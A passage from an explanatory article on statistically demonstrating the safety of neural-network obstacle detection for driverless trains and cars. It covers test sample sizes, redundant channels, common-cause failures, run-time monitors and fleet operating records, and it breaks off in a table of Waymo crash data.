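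5. They estimate how probable an undiscovered class could be without having turned up in the test, and count all images in such a class as misses.

The residual error probability is the sum of the probabilities of all known classes of missed obstacles, plus the probability of an undiscovered class. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, describe an earlier version of this estimate based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets someone has to buy to get every picture in a series. The later version uses that problem only for a first guess at the batch size.

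Peleska and colleagues illustrate the effort with invented inputs. They assume ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. With three classes for each combination, there are 165 classes of missed obstacles and another 165 of false alarms. Each kind of error occurs in 2% of images, so a single class has a probability of 0.00012. Seeing every class takes 52,617 images on average, and 90,000 were always enough in simulations. With five batches of this size, or 450,000 images, the upper bound on the share of images with a missed obstacle is about 0.021. Half the images show an obstacle, so this corresponds to missing about 4.2% of obstacles.

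They simulate the test with different probabilities for the undiscovered class. A class with probability 10⁻⁴ appeared in every simulated batch, but one with probability 10⁻⁵ was absent from one of the five. They conclude that any overlooked class has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵. The rule for error-free tests gives a similar answer more simply. If none of 450,000 images falls outside the known classes, the combined probability of all undiscovered classes is below 3/450,000, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶, at 95% confidence.

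This method estimates the miss rate as the ordinary test does, by dividing the number of misses by the number of images. The classes do not change the estimate, but they provide evidence that the network has stopped showing new kinds of behaviour. This evidence is useful when the images are not a truly random sample.

### What the Bremen test assumes

The method assumes that testers can draw images at random from a database that represents real obstacles. In 2023, Peleska and colleagues knew of no public collection of images of real railway obstacles and expected to rely heavily on altered and synthetic ones. If the database has no images of pedestrians in low sun, the test cannot reveal a class for them.

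It also assumes that the network classifies either all images in a class correctly or all of them incorrectly. But the straight line between a picture of a car and a picture of a person passes through blends of the two. Nobody has a correct label for a blend, so the developers can check whether the network's answer stays the same along the line but not whether it stays correct.

So far, the group has tried only the class-finding part, and only on a very small network. The test used MNIST, a standard set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. The digits 0, 1 and 2 stood for three types of obstacle, and the other digits for a clear track. The network had one image filter and one hidden layer of 128 units, with roughly 26,000 parameters. The procedure found five classes, apart from a few misclassified images. It took more than three hours on the largest set, which had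 41,377 training images.

The network missed an obstacle in six of the 60,000 training images, or 0.01%, and in 52 of the 10,000 test images, or 0.52%. About three images in ten show an obstacle digit, so it missed about 1.7% of the obstacles in the test set. Peleska and colleagues conclude that the network is suitable for the detection system of a freight train, but a test on handwritten digits cannot show that. They expect the method to work on colour images and planned to try it on a full-size object detector. The number of classes in such a detector matters a great deal, because the batches have to include even the rarest class. If a class had a probability of one in a million, the batches would need several million images.

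### Metrics that carry their own uncertainty

Developers usually report a network's performance as a single figure, such as its recall, the share of objects that it finds. Subjective logic is a way of keeping the uncertainty attached to that figure. It turns r successes and s failures into an opinion with three parts that add up to 1:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

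The 2 is a conventional weight for prior knowledge. The uncertainty is 1 with no data and shrinks as results come in. Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution over the true success rate. The logic also has rules for combining opinions.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic to assess whether a network satisfies a safety contract, meaning a guaranteed level of performance under stated assumptions about its inputs. According to Pai, they suggest that such evaluations could also help set the target values but do not explain how.

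*Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, an article by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives a related example in which a network recognises 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. The article recommends using the lower end of the 95% interval, 96%, as a more conservative figure. This doubles the miss rate that goes into the risk budget, from 2% to 4%.

The article then lowers the recall from 96%, an ordinary statistical bound, to 95% by combining it with a measurement of calibration, which describes how well the network's stated confidence matches its actual success. This step is harder to justify because poor calibration does not change the number of signs the network missed. The 95% depends on a judgement about how much poor calibration should weaken trust in the measured recall.

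### Separate error rates for separate situations

A single error rate can hide conditions in which the network performs much worse. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides operating conditions into situations, such as "rain, night" or "clear, daytime", and keeps a separate opinion for each. When the system cannot tell which situation it is in, it splits the evidence by probability. If the probability of rain is 0.8, a miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. The overall error rate is the average over all situations, weighted by how often each one occurs.

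Herd and colleagues first simulated eight situations with known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had converged towards the true rates and were most precise for common situations. They then trained the object detector YOLOv12-Large on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images, and evaluated it on the 10,000 validation images. The results for people were as follows.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
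|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall miss rate of 35% reflects almost nothing about performance in fog, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. On a foggy coast where one person in ten appeared in such conditions, the overall miss rate would rise to about 39%. Combining the separate opinions gives the same overall recall of 65.3%, but with 21 times as much uncertainty. For the other classes reported, the uncertainty was 15 to 25 times as large.

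Herd and colleagues suggest that engineers use the separate results to decide where to improve the network and where to collect more data. They class fog at dawn or dusk as a situation where recall seems adequate but uncertain. That seems wrong, since the 95% interval, about 10% to 44%, lies entirely below the recall in clear weather. The 22 cases already indicate a serious weakness, though not how large it is.

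The stated uncertainties are probably too low because the method treats each person as an independent trial. Several people often appear in the same image, and the 22 people in fog may come from only a few scenes. The method also counts a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as a nearby one in full view, so a recall of 65% does not mean that a car would hit a third of the pedestrians it encounters.

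Defining situations more finely gives a clearer picture but requires much more data. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1% in every combination would take nearly 18 million obstacles, even if the network never missed one. Where data are scarce, the result depends on the starting assumption. The validation images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The observed recall was therefore 0%, but the method gives an estimate of 33% because it starts from a neutral value of 50%.

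### Wrong labels, reused tests and change

Even a large, well-chosen sample measures only how often the network agrees with the labels. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect network appears to have an error rate of 10⁻³, and the developers cannot demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁴ without reviewing every apparent error. Real errors can also go uncounted. For example, a person in grey clothing against a low sun is hard for both the network and a human annotator to see, and if both miss that person, the test counts a dangerous error as a correct result.

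Labelling test results with the wrong situation also distorts the estimated error rate. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-weather results into the foggy category, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. Even a few moved results had a visible effect because that category contained so little data.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, suggests counting a correct answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason. Peleska and colleagues adopt this rule and give the example of a network that identifies a hat only because there is a face underneath. Such a network might not recognise a hat on a table.

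Testing repeatedly on the same images weakens the result, and testing many networks weakens it even when each has a separate test set. If developers test 20 networks at 95% confidence, each with an error rate just above the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If they choose the 20 candidates beforehand, they can correct for this by doubling the size of the error-free test. There is no such simple correction if they look at the errors and adjust the network after each attempt. Test images that have been used in training are nearly worthless as evidence, because the digit network's error rate was about 50 times higher on new images than on its training images. Gleirscher and colleagues have developers retrain the network on more samples and repeat the test whenever too many images fit no known class, and each repetition needs new images.

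The operational profile can also change after the test, and the miss rate with it, so Pai asks developers to consider how long the distribution of inputs will stay stable. Collecting more results helps only if the new ones carry enough weight. CUBICS weights old and new results equally. If a network had an error rate of 1% over 10,000 demands and a change in the surroundings raised it to 5%, the estimate would be only about 1.4% after another 1,000 demands.

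### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Because the error rate is an average over natural inputs, a random test gives almost no information about inputs that an attacker chooses. Suppose the train's network misses any object that carries a certain printed pattern, and the pattern appears by chance in one natural scene in a billion. An attacker who knows the pattern needs only one printout, but a test with 450,000 random images would miss the pattern 99.96% of the time. An error-free result is therefore almost as likely for this network as for one that is immune to the pattern, so it gives developers no useful evidence of which one they have. Random sampling would need three billion images to find the pattern with a probability of 95%.

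The Bremen test has the same limitation, although it examines the network's structure. Peleska and colleagues neglect an undiscovered class with a probability of 10⁻⁵ because it hardly affects the hazard rate. Neglecting it is right for accidental errors, but an attacker who finds such a class can make it occur on every attempt. Gleirscher and colleagues advise developers to check that the network is free of adversarial examples before the statistical test, mainly to avoid repeating the test after retraining. They do this check with a separate method, not with the random sample.

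Dividing the operating conditions more finely does not solve the problem either. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall estimate does not account for adversarial conditions missing from their list of situations. Developers could add "sign with a sticker" as a situation, but to weight it they would need to know how often such attacks occur.

Random sampling can measure how well one attack works. Testers can choose road signs at random, put the same sticker on each and count how many the network misses. If it misses none of 299 signs, they can say with 95% confidence that this sticker succeeds on fewer than 1% of signs, but they would have to repeat the test for any other sticker.

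## Modelling redundant channels and run-time monitors

A network that misses 4% of obstacles, on a train that meets two obstacles a day, causes a dangerous event about every 300 hours. SIL 3 allows at most one in ten million hours. Even if a single network met that limit, developers would have to test it on about 2.5 million obstacles without a miss to show this at 95% confidence. Designers therefore combine several imperfect detectors, so that the train is in danger only when all of them fail together, or add a run-time monitor that catches some of the errors.

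### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues calculate the risk for driverless freight trains on the open railway network. They limit the speed to 120 km/h because they know of no reliable failure figures for camera-based detection on faster trains. Their target is at most 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. They consider this strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

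The basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera, processor board and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing without learning. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, so it misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it. Three modules feed a second voter, which lets the train continue only if all three report a clear track and triggers an emergency stop if they disagree.

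If every channel misses 4% of obstacles and all errors are independent, the probabilities multiply.

| Design | Probability of missing an obstacle | Dangerous events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module (two channels) | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules (four channels) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules (six channels) | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

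The original paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, but the later report by Peleska and colleagues has the correct figure. Two modules just miss the target, and three beat it by a factor of almost 300.

The drawback is more false alarms, since any one of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel raised a false alarm once in 100 hours, the train would stop unnecessarily about every 17 hours. Peleska and colleagues suggest that better channels would allow a less strict rule, under which two modules out of three are enough to declare the track clear. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, that rule gives 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous events per hour, which exceeds the target. The rule would meet the target if each channel missed no more than about 2.5%.

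### What the model checker calculates

Gleirscher and colleagues obtain the figure for one module by stochastic model checking, in which a program computes the probability that a random process reaches a given kind of state. Their model is a continuous-time Markov chain, a set of states with a rate for each jump between them. Each state records the stage each channel has reached (sensing, perceiving, communicating or voting), the result it carries and whether the voter has raised an error flag. At each step, a component either works correctly or fails with a given probability. The program then adds up the probabilities of all the ways an obstacle or a degraded image can go unreported and no error flag is raised.

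The two channels' miss probabilities remain symbols, so engineers can later put measured values into the resulting formula. Sensor and voter faults hardly matter, and the module's failure probability is practically the product of the two miss probabilities. The model cannot show that the channels' errors are independent, because independence is one of its inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
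| Miss probability of each channel | 0.04 | Assumed; published results suggest that no current method gets below 0.02 |
| Obstacles or degraded images | 2 per 24 hours | Assumed |
| Dependence between the two channels of a module | None | A proposed test, with no result reported |
| Dependence between the three modules | None | Assumed, given different training and software |
| Faults in software, wiring and voters | Negligible or very rare | Assumes SIL 4 development; railway experts found the estimates plausible |
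| Fog, snow or sandstorms | At least one channel notices and the train stops | Assumed |

The statistical test from the same group should eventually provide a measured value to replace the assumed 0.04. The exact value is not critical, because even if every channel missed one obstacle in ten, six independent channels would produce 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous events per hour and still meet the target. The calculation also doesn't count a second look at the same obstacle as another chance to detect it, so it avoids the problem of correlated video frames. The result depends almost entirely on the channels being independent.

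### Testing for independence

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test that compares the reasons for each channel's decisions. For every test image, an algorithm finds the pixels essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two channels' sets of pixels are statistically independent. If they are not, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

Checking whether two channels rely on different parts of an image seems to be the wrong way to judge a redundant pair. Two channels that both detect a person correctly will probably both rely on the pixels that show the person, so the test could reject a good pair. It could also accept a bad pair, because two channels can examine different parts of a dark, low-contrast image and both miss the person.

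Counting joint misses would test independence more directly. With miss rates of 4%, two independent channels should both miss about 16 of 10,000 obstacles. If they both missed 100, the developers would know that the channels were not independent. For all six channels, however, the expected rate is one joint miss in 244 million obstacles, which is too low to check by counting.

Reliability engineers often allow for common-cause failures with a factor β, the share of each channel's failures that affects all channels at once. For two channels with the same miss probability *p*:

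P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each channel misses with probability *p* = 10⁻³ and the two fail independently, both miss with a probability of 10⁻⁶. If they share 5% of their failures, the shared failures contribute 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the independent ones 9 × 10⁻⁷, for a total of about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. The second channel then reduces the risk by a factor of 20 instead of 1,000. A third channel that shares the same 5% hardly reduces it further.

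If 5% of each channel's misses were common to all six channels, the freight train would have 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous events per hour. That is slightly worse than a single module with independent channels, and about 1,700 times the target. To meet the target, the six channels could share at most about one in 33,000 of each channel's misses. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129, a railway safety standard, allows redundancy arguments only for random hardware faults, and they use UL 4600 to cover the network's errors.

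### How often different networks fail together

Measurements suggest that channels share a large part of their failures. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran five detectors of different designs on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. The first detector made at least one error in 31.1% of the images and the second in 39.5% (calculated from the paper's results). If these errors were independent, both detectors would have erred in 12.3% of the images, but they did so in 29.0%. All five detectors erred in 22.9% of the images.

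These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because two detectors can make errors about different objects in the same image. Nagao and Machida therefore also count errors object by object, including false detections. The first detector's error rate was then 19.4%, and the rate of errors common to all detectors fell to 9.6% with two detectors and 4.4% with five. Adding detectors therefore helps, but much less than independence would predict. Even if each of the other four detectors were wrong about 40% of the objects, five independent detectors would all be wrong about only 0.5%.

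The rate of shared errors clearly depended on which detectors were paired. Two detectors from the same family, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, shared errors on 15.6% of objects, compared with 7.1% for two less similar detectors, FCOS and SSD. Giving one network four extra cameras, mounted 30 or 60 centimetres to the side, reduced the shared errors to 9.7%, about the same as adding a single different network.

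Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found a similar pattern with small image classifiers, each trained on 2,000 pictures and tested on 500. Errors were strongly correlated between networks of similar design but only weakly between convolutional networks (the usual type for images) and other kinds of model. They left the models unoptimised to get more varied errors, so the values may not apply to a well-trained obstacle detector. The pattern still supports pairing a neural network with conventional image processing, as in the freight train.

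Separate development alone does not guarantee different errors. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) cites classical experiments in which independently written programs often failed on the same inputs, because they shared a specification and some inputs were difficult for all of them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment with 48 AI-written programs, comparing the number of inputs on which at least two programs fail with the number expected from their individual failure rates. Groups of programs failed on the same inputs even when different coding agents wrote them in different programming languages. Obstacle detectors also share difficult inputs, such as a person in grey clothing in front of a low sun.

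### Transfer makes an attack a common cause

An attacker can produce shared failures on purpose. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even one with a different design. Researchers call this transfer. A likely reason is that networks trained on similar images learn to rely on similar features, so a pattern that disturbs those features can affect them all. Transfer allows an attacker to develop a pattern on a publicly available network and use it against a train whose network they have never seen.

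*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and check software, warns that every learned member of a mixed group remains exposed to transferable attacks. Buying from different suppliers is weak evidence of independence because the suppliers train on overlapping public data.

For an attack on two channels, the relevant formula is

P(both fooled) = P(first fooled) × P(second fooled, given that the first is fooled)

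Suppose a printed pattern fools the first network in half of all attempts, and also fools the second in 40% of those cases (the transfer rate). Both networks then fail in 20% of attempts. If each network accidentally misses one obstacle in 1,000 and these misses are independent, the risk calculation gives a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁶, which is 200,000 times lower. These figures are invented, but a real transfer rate need not be high to make the accidental figure irrelevant. An attacker with copies of both networks can search for a pattern that fools both, without relying on transfer.

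Diversity may still make attacks harder. Li and colleagues cite research in which diverse groups of models resisted adversarial attacks better. In the freight train, a pattern designed to confuse a neural network might have no effect on the conventional channel. But an attacker could hide an obstacle from both kinds of channel by covering it with cloth the colour of the track bed. Gleirscher and colleagues include no term for an attacker in their hazard rate. The voting rule also helps an attacker who only wants to stop the train, because fooling one of the six channels is enough.

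### Cameras, lidar and radar

Sensors of different types should share fewer causes of failure than six cameras do. Darkness affects a camera but not a radar, and a flat printed pattern has little effect on radio waves. Peleska and colleagues expect that adding radar, lidar or infrared sensors could make detection more trustworthy, if similar risk calculations exist for those sensors.

A physical object can be a common cause of failure for camera, lidar and radar, even though they work on different principles, because its shape and surface can affect all three. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes how Cao and colleagues used 3D-printed objects in 2021 to fool a camera and a lidar at the same time, evading every combined detector they tested. In 2024, Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that measured error correlations) attacked camera, lidar and radar with a single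 object.

An attacker may not need to deceive every sensor. The survey also reports that Hallyburton and colleagues compromised all eight perception algorithms they tested by sending false laser signals to the lidar, even though some of the algorithms also used a camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five algorithms that combine a camera with a radar. Altering only the camera images substantially worsened object detection and distance estimates, and even moderate alterations caused severe degradation.

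The risk therefore depends on how the system combines its sensors. In many systems, one network merges the camera and radar data and produces a single output, so a corrupted camera image can outweigh a correct radar signal. If the radar has its own channel and can trigger the brakes on its own, the attacker has to defeat it as well. However, *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, lists known attacks on each of the three sensors, including one that uses metal foil against radar. A second type of sensor makes an attack harder and probably makes attempts rarer, but engineers cannot simply multiply the sensors' failure probabilities when one person is attacking both.

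### The credit for a run-time monitor

With a run-time monitor in place, the remaining error rate is a product:

missed errors = error rate × share of errors that the monitor misses

If a network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of those misses, the remaining miss rate is 10⁻⁴ per obstacle. The 90% has to refer to the network's actual errors. A monitor that recognises 90% of foggy images can still miss most of the network's errors if they occur mainly in sunshine.

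Developers need a sample of errors to demonstrate what share a monitor catches, and a good network makes few. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of errors, they need 29 errors, all of them caught. At one error per 1,000 obstacles, that means testing about 29,000 obstacles. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) allows for this sampling error. In its example, a monitor catches 85 failures in a test, but at 99.99% confidence the developers can claim a detection share of only about 0.30. The monitor would then reduce an error rate of 10⁻³ only to 7 × 10⁻⁴.

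Monitors also raise false alarms. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore proposes measuring the safety gained, the hazard that remains and the availability lost. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes the conflict between safety and availability in a robot arm working beside a person. The institute added several protective measures around the learned controller and ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure made the robot safer and the combination worked best, but the system sometimes intervened when the controller would have finished safely by itself.

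Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* on the safe.trAIn project, which developed a safety argument for a driverless regional train. The project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with rare situations, uncertainty in the network's output or gradual changes in the input data. All three require a reliable monitor during operation. Methods for detecting data changes exist, but the project had not applied them to its train.

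### SafeML in a line of cars

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects a monitor called SafeML to a safety model that updates while the vehicle is moving. Its example is a simulated platoon, a line of automated cars following a human-driven one, in which a neural network reads speed limit signs.

SafeML compares each new image with the training images of the sign that the network predicts. It measures how far apart the pixel values are in red, green and blue, then uses repeated random sampling to estimate how often a difference that large would arise by chance. If the probability is 1% or less in any colour, SafeML flags the image as unreliable.

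The flag goes into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes and effects with a probability for each link. The network also uses the car's speed, its distance from the car ahead and the quality of the sensor data to calculate a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the critical state, the car stops relying on the sign reader and falls back on simpler distance control.

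When distances were safe and the car's speed was below the limit the network had read, the SafeML flag raised the probability of the critical state from 4% to 54% and lowered that of the fully safe state from 42% to 2%. Without SafeML, the model still gave "fully safe" the highest probability when a misread sign concealed that the car was speeding.

The test of the monitor itself was very small, with ten cases in the results table. The network misread the sign in six of them, and SafeML flagged all six. It also flagged two of the four signs that the network read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues call these false alarms non-disruptive, but a car that rejected half of all correctly read signs would get little use from its sign reader. Even if the six errors were a random sample, they would show with 95% confidence only that SafeML catches at least 61% of errors. The 54% depends on the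 probabilities that the designers gave to the links, so it is not a failure rate either. The study shows how a monitor's warning can change a vehicle's behaviour, but it does not give a figure for the risk budget.

### Why monitors may miss attacks

Arshadizadeh and colleagues include adversarial input among the causes of the critical state, but they did not test an attack. One of their flagged images was dark and partly hidden, which changes the pixel values much more than a small sticker on a sign does. Rearranging an image's pixels could make the sign unrecognisable without changing the overall distribution of values.

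Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, explain the problem in more general terms. They distinguish three types of monitor and combine them in a system that finds runways in images taken during landing:

- The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted range.
- The second compares an image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and information content with the training images.
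- The third examines the network's internal values and looks for patterns that differ from those of correct detections.

An attack can leave the aircraft's position unchanged and produce an image that closely resembles the training data, so it can pass the first two checks. Dario and colleagues therefore class adversarial attacks as errors on ordinary-looking inputs and assign them to the third type. However, in their experiment they altered images only by changing the brightness or adding two kinds of blur, fog and random noise. The experiment included no attacks, so it cannot show how many the third monitor would catch.

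A monitor needs a separate credit for attacks. Suppose it catches 90% of accidental misses but only 10% of successful attacks on the network. It then reduces the accidental miss rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, but an attack that worked in 80% of attempts still works in 72%. If attackers have a copy of the monitor, they can search for a pattern that fools the network without triggering an alarm, and the credit for attacks could fall to zero.

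## Evidence from systems in operation

Safety engineers call an argument from operating experience "proven in use". A train in service gets its inputs from the real operational profile, so nobody has to guess which images are representative. Its camera, network, monitor and brakes also run together, so the evidence includes their shared failures.

### Failure-free hours

If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). Setting this to 5% gives the running time needed for 95% confidence:

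t = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3/λ

The rule for error-free test images also applies to failure-free operating hours. A system needs 3 × 10⁷ hours without a dangerous failure to support a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. One train running continuously would take about 3,400 years. A thousand identical trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take six years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours.

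Braband and Schäbe quote minimums of 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. The SIL 1 figure supports a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of its band, while the SIL 4 figure supports 10⁻⁸, the lenient end of its band. Using the lenient end for both gives 3 × 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁸ hours, and using the strict end gives 3 × 10⁶ and 3 × 10⁹. In both cases SIL 4 requires 1,000 times as many hours as SIL 1, not the 100 times given by their figures. Braband and Schäbe note that even their own figures are hard to reach in practice, and conclude that assessors have to analyse the model itself.

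The operating hours also have to include events that the safety function must handle. If an obstacle appears once in 1,000 hours, 3 × 10⁷ hours include about 30,000 obstacles. The same number of hours on a fenced metro line might include almost none, and would then provide very little evidence about obstacle detection.

### The limit on proving very high reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot confirm failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour in any practical time. They also rejected redundant programs as a way around this limit, because showing that the programs fail independently would take just as much testing.

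Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 10,000 without one, and about one chance in 11 of running another 100,000.

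*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* recounts, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Some of the RAND report's other comparisons need hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

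### Adding prior evidence

Developers always know something about a train before they put it into service. Bayesian statistics accounts for this knowledge by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updating it with operating experience. However, nobody can justify a complete prior. An engineer might be 80% sure that the rate is below some value, but have no view on how the remaining probability is spread.

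Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to autonomous vehicles, requires only the partial statement. Among all the priors that agree with it, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Suppose the engineers have prior confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and want to show that it is at most p, a higher rate. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly ε or just above p. After t failure-free hours, their confidence in the target is then at least

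θe^(−εt) / (θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt))

If engineers are already 90% confident that a train's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, they need 8.3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours to reach 95% confidence that it meets a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is a little over a quarter of the 3 × 10⁷ hours they would need without that initial confidence. If they are only 50% confident at the start, they need 3.3 × 10⁷ hours, so their initial confidence saves no time.

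*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible level. Supporting 90% confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour by operation alone would take 2.3 × 10⁸ hours, so engineers must get that prior confidence from their design and development process. Relying on the process can be reasonable for a simple relay circuit, but it is much harder to defend for a neural network that nobody can check against a specification.

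Another weak point is the assumption that successive hours or miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops this assumption for autonomous vehicles, whose software it treats as likely to contain faults. In its calculations, each failure increases the distance the fleet has to drive to demonstrate reliability, and consecutive failures increase it further.

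### Driving less for the same evidence

Carmakers also face this problem with ordinary driver assistance. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed, gives an example in which the hazard is automatic emergency braking that activates for no reason. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) use this example as a baseline and examine ten ways to reduce the driving needed for validation.

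The baseline requires unintended braking to be at least as rare as rear-end collisions caused by human drivers, measured by the average distance between events. The test distance is −ln(α) divided by the accepted rate, where 1 − α is the confidence. If the accepted rate were one event per million kilometres, the test would take 1.1 million kilometres at the 67% confidence used in the standard's example, 3.0 million at 95% and 4.6 million at 99%. Betschinske and colleagues say the distance increases by a factor of 4.6 from 67% to 99% confidence, but their formula gives 4.2. A single unintended braking fails the test, and the developers may not then drive further, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass by luck.

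One way to save distance is to allow for errors that do no harm. The permitted rate of unintended braking is

accepted rate of harm / (P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severe outcome))

Suppose another car is close behind in 20% of cases, its driver fails to react in time in 10% of those, and half of the resulting collisions injure someone. Then one in 100 unintended brakings causes an injury, and the test distance needed for a given injury target falls by a factor of 100. These figures are invented, and real figures can depend on the system under test, because an automated car influences the situations it gets into.

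Another approach splits the hazardous event into a trigger and a response, which for the train are an obstacle and a miss. Developers can estimate the obstacle frequency and the miss probability separately, but the chances of error in the two estimates add up. With a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour and at most one obstacle in 1,000 hours, the permitted miss probability is 10⁻⁴. Showing this at 97.5% confidence requires about 37,000 obstacles without a miss, and leaves 2.5% for an error in the obstacle frequency. Waiting for that many obstacles in normal service would take longer than the original test. The method therefore saves time only if developers can stage obstacles or collect them elsewhere, and can show that these are as hard to detect as those in normal service.

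Changing the statistical method helps less than it seems to. With the Jeffreys prior, a common "uninformative" prior, the distance the car must drive without a failure falls from 3.0 to 1.9 divided by the accepted rate. This cuts the driving by 36% without adding any information about the car, and Betschinske and colleagues reject it as a justification. Sequential testing, which evaluates the results continuously, allows developers to continue after a failure. But at 99% confidence, it requires less driving than the baseline only if it has a more than 90% chance of rejecting a system that meets the developers' own design goal.

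The other methods save distance in different ways.

| Method | Where the saving comes from | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant channels | Each channel has a weaker target | Channels may share causes of failure |
| Demanding routes | Hazardous situations come up more often | No tested way to convert results to normal driving |
| Near misses | Frequent close calls help to predict rare collisions | The result depends on how engineers measure closeness |
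| Replayed recordings | New software runs on old sensor data | New sensors make the recordings unsuitable |
| Selected scenarios | The test leaves out uneventful driving | No agreed measure of sufficient coverage |

Analysing near misses looks the most promising of the methods for reducing test driving. In earlier studies, it needed much less driving than the baseline method to predict collision rates consistent with traffic statistics. Betschinske and colleagues give no figure for the overall reduction in driving, and conclude that no method can fully replace driving on real roads.

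The baseline itself depends on counting failures correctly. According to *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), test engineers often rely on their own judgement to decide whether an emergency braking system braked for a good reason. If the test allows no failures, one lenient judgement can turn a fail into a pass.

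### The record of a driverless fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a US operator of driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. This is almost equal to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, a distance that seemed unattainable for test fleets in 2016.

The comparison group is all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human crash rates by where its own cars drive and counts crashes regardless of fault. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. The 95% upper bound on a count of three is 7.8. Its cars had 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 437 expected. The table shows crashes with any reported injury.

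| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
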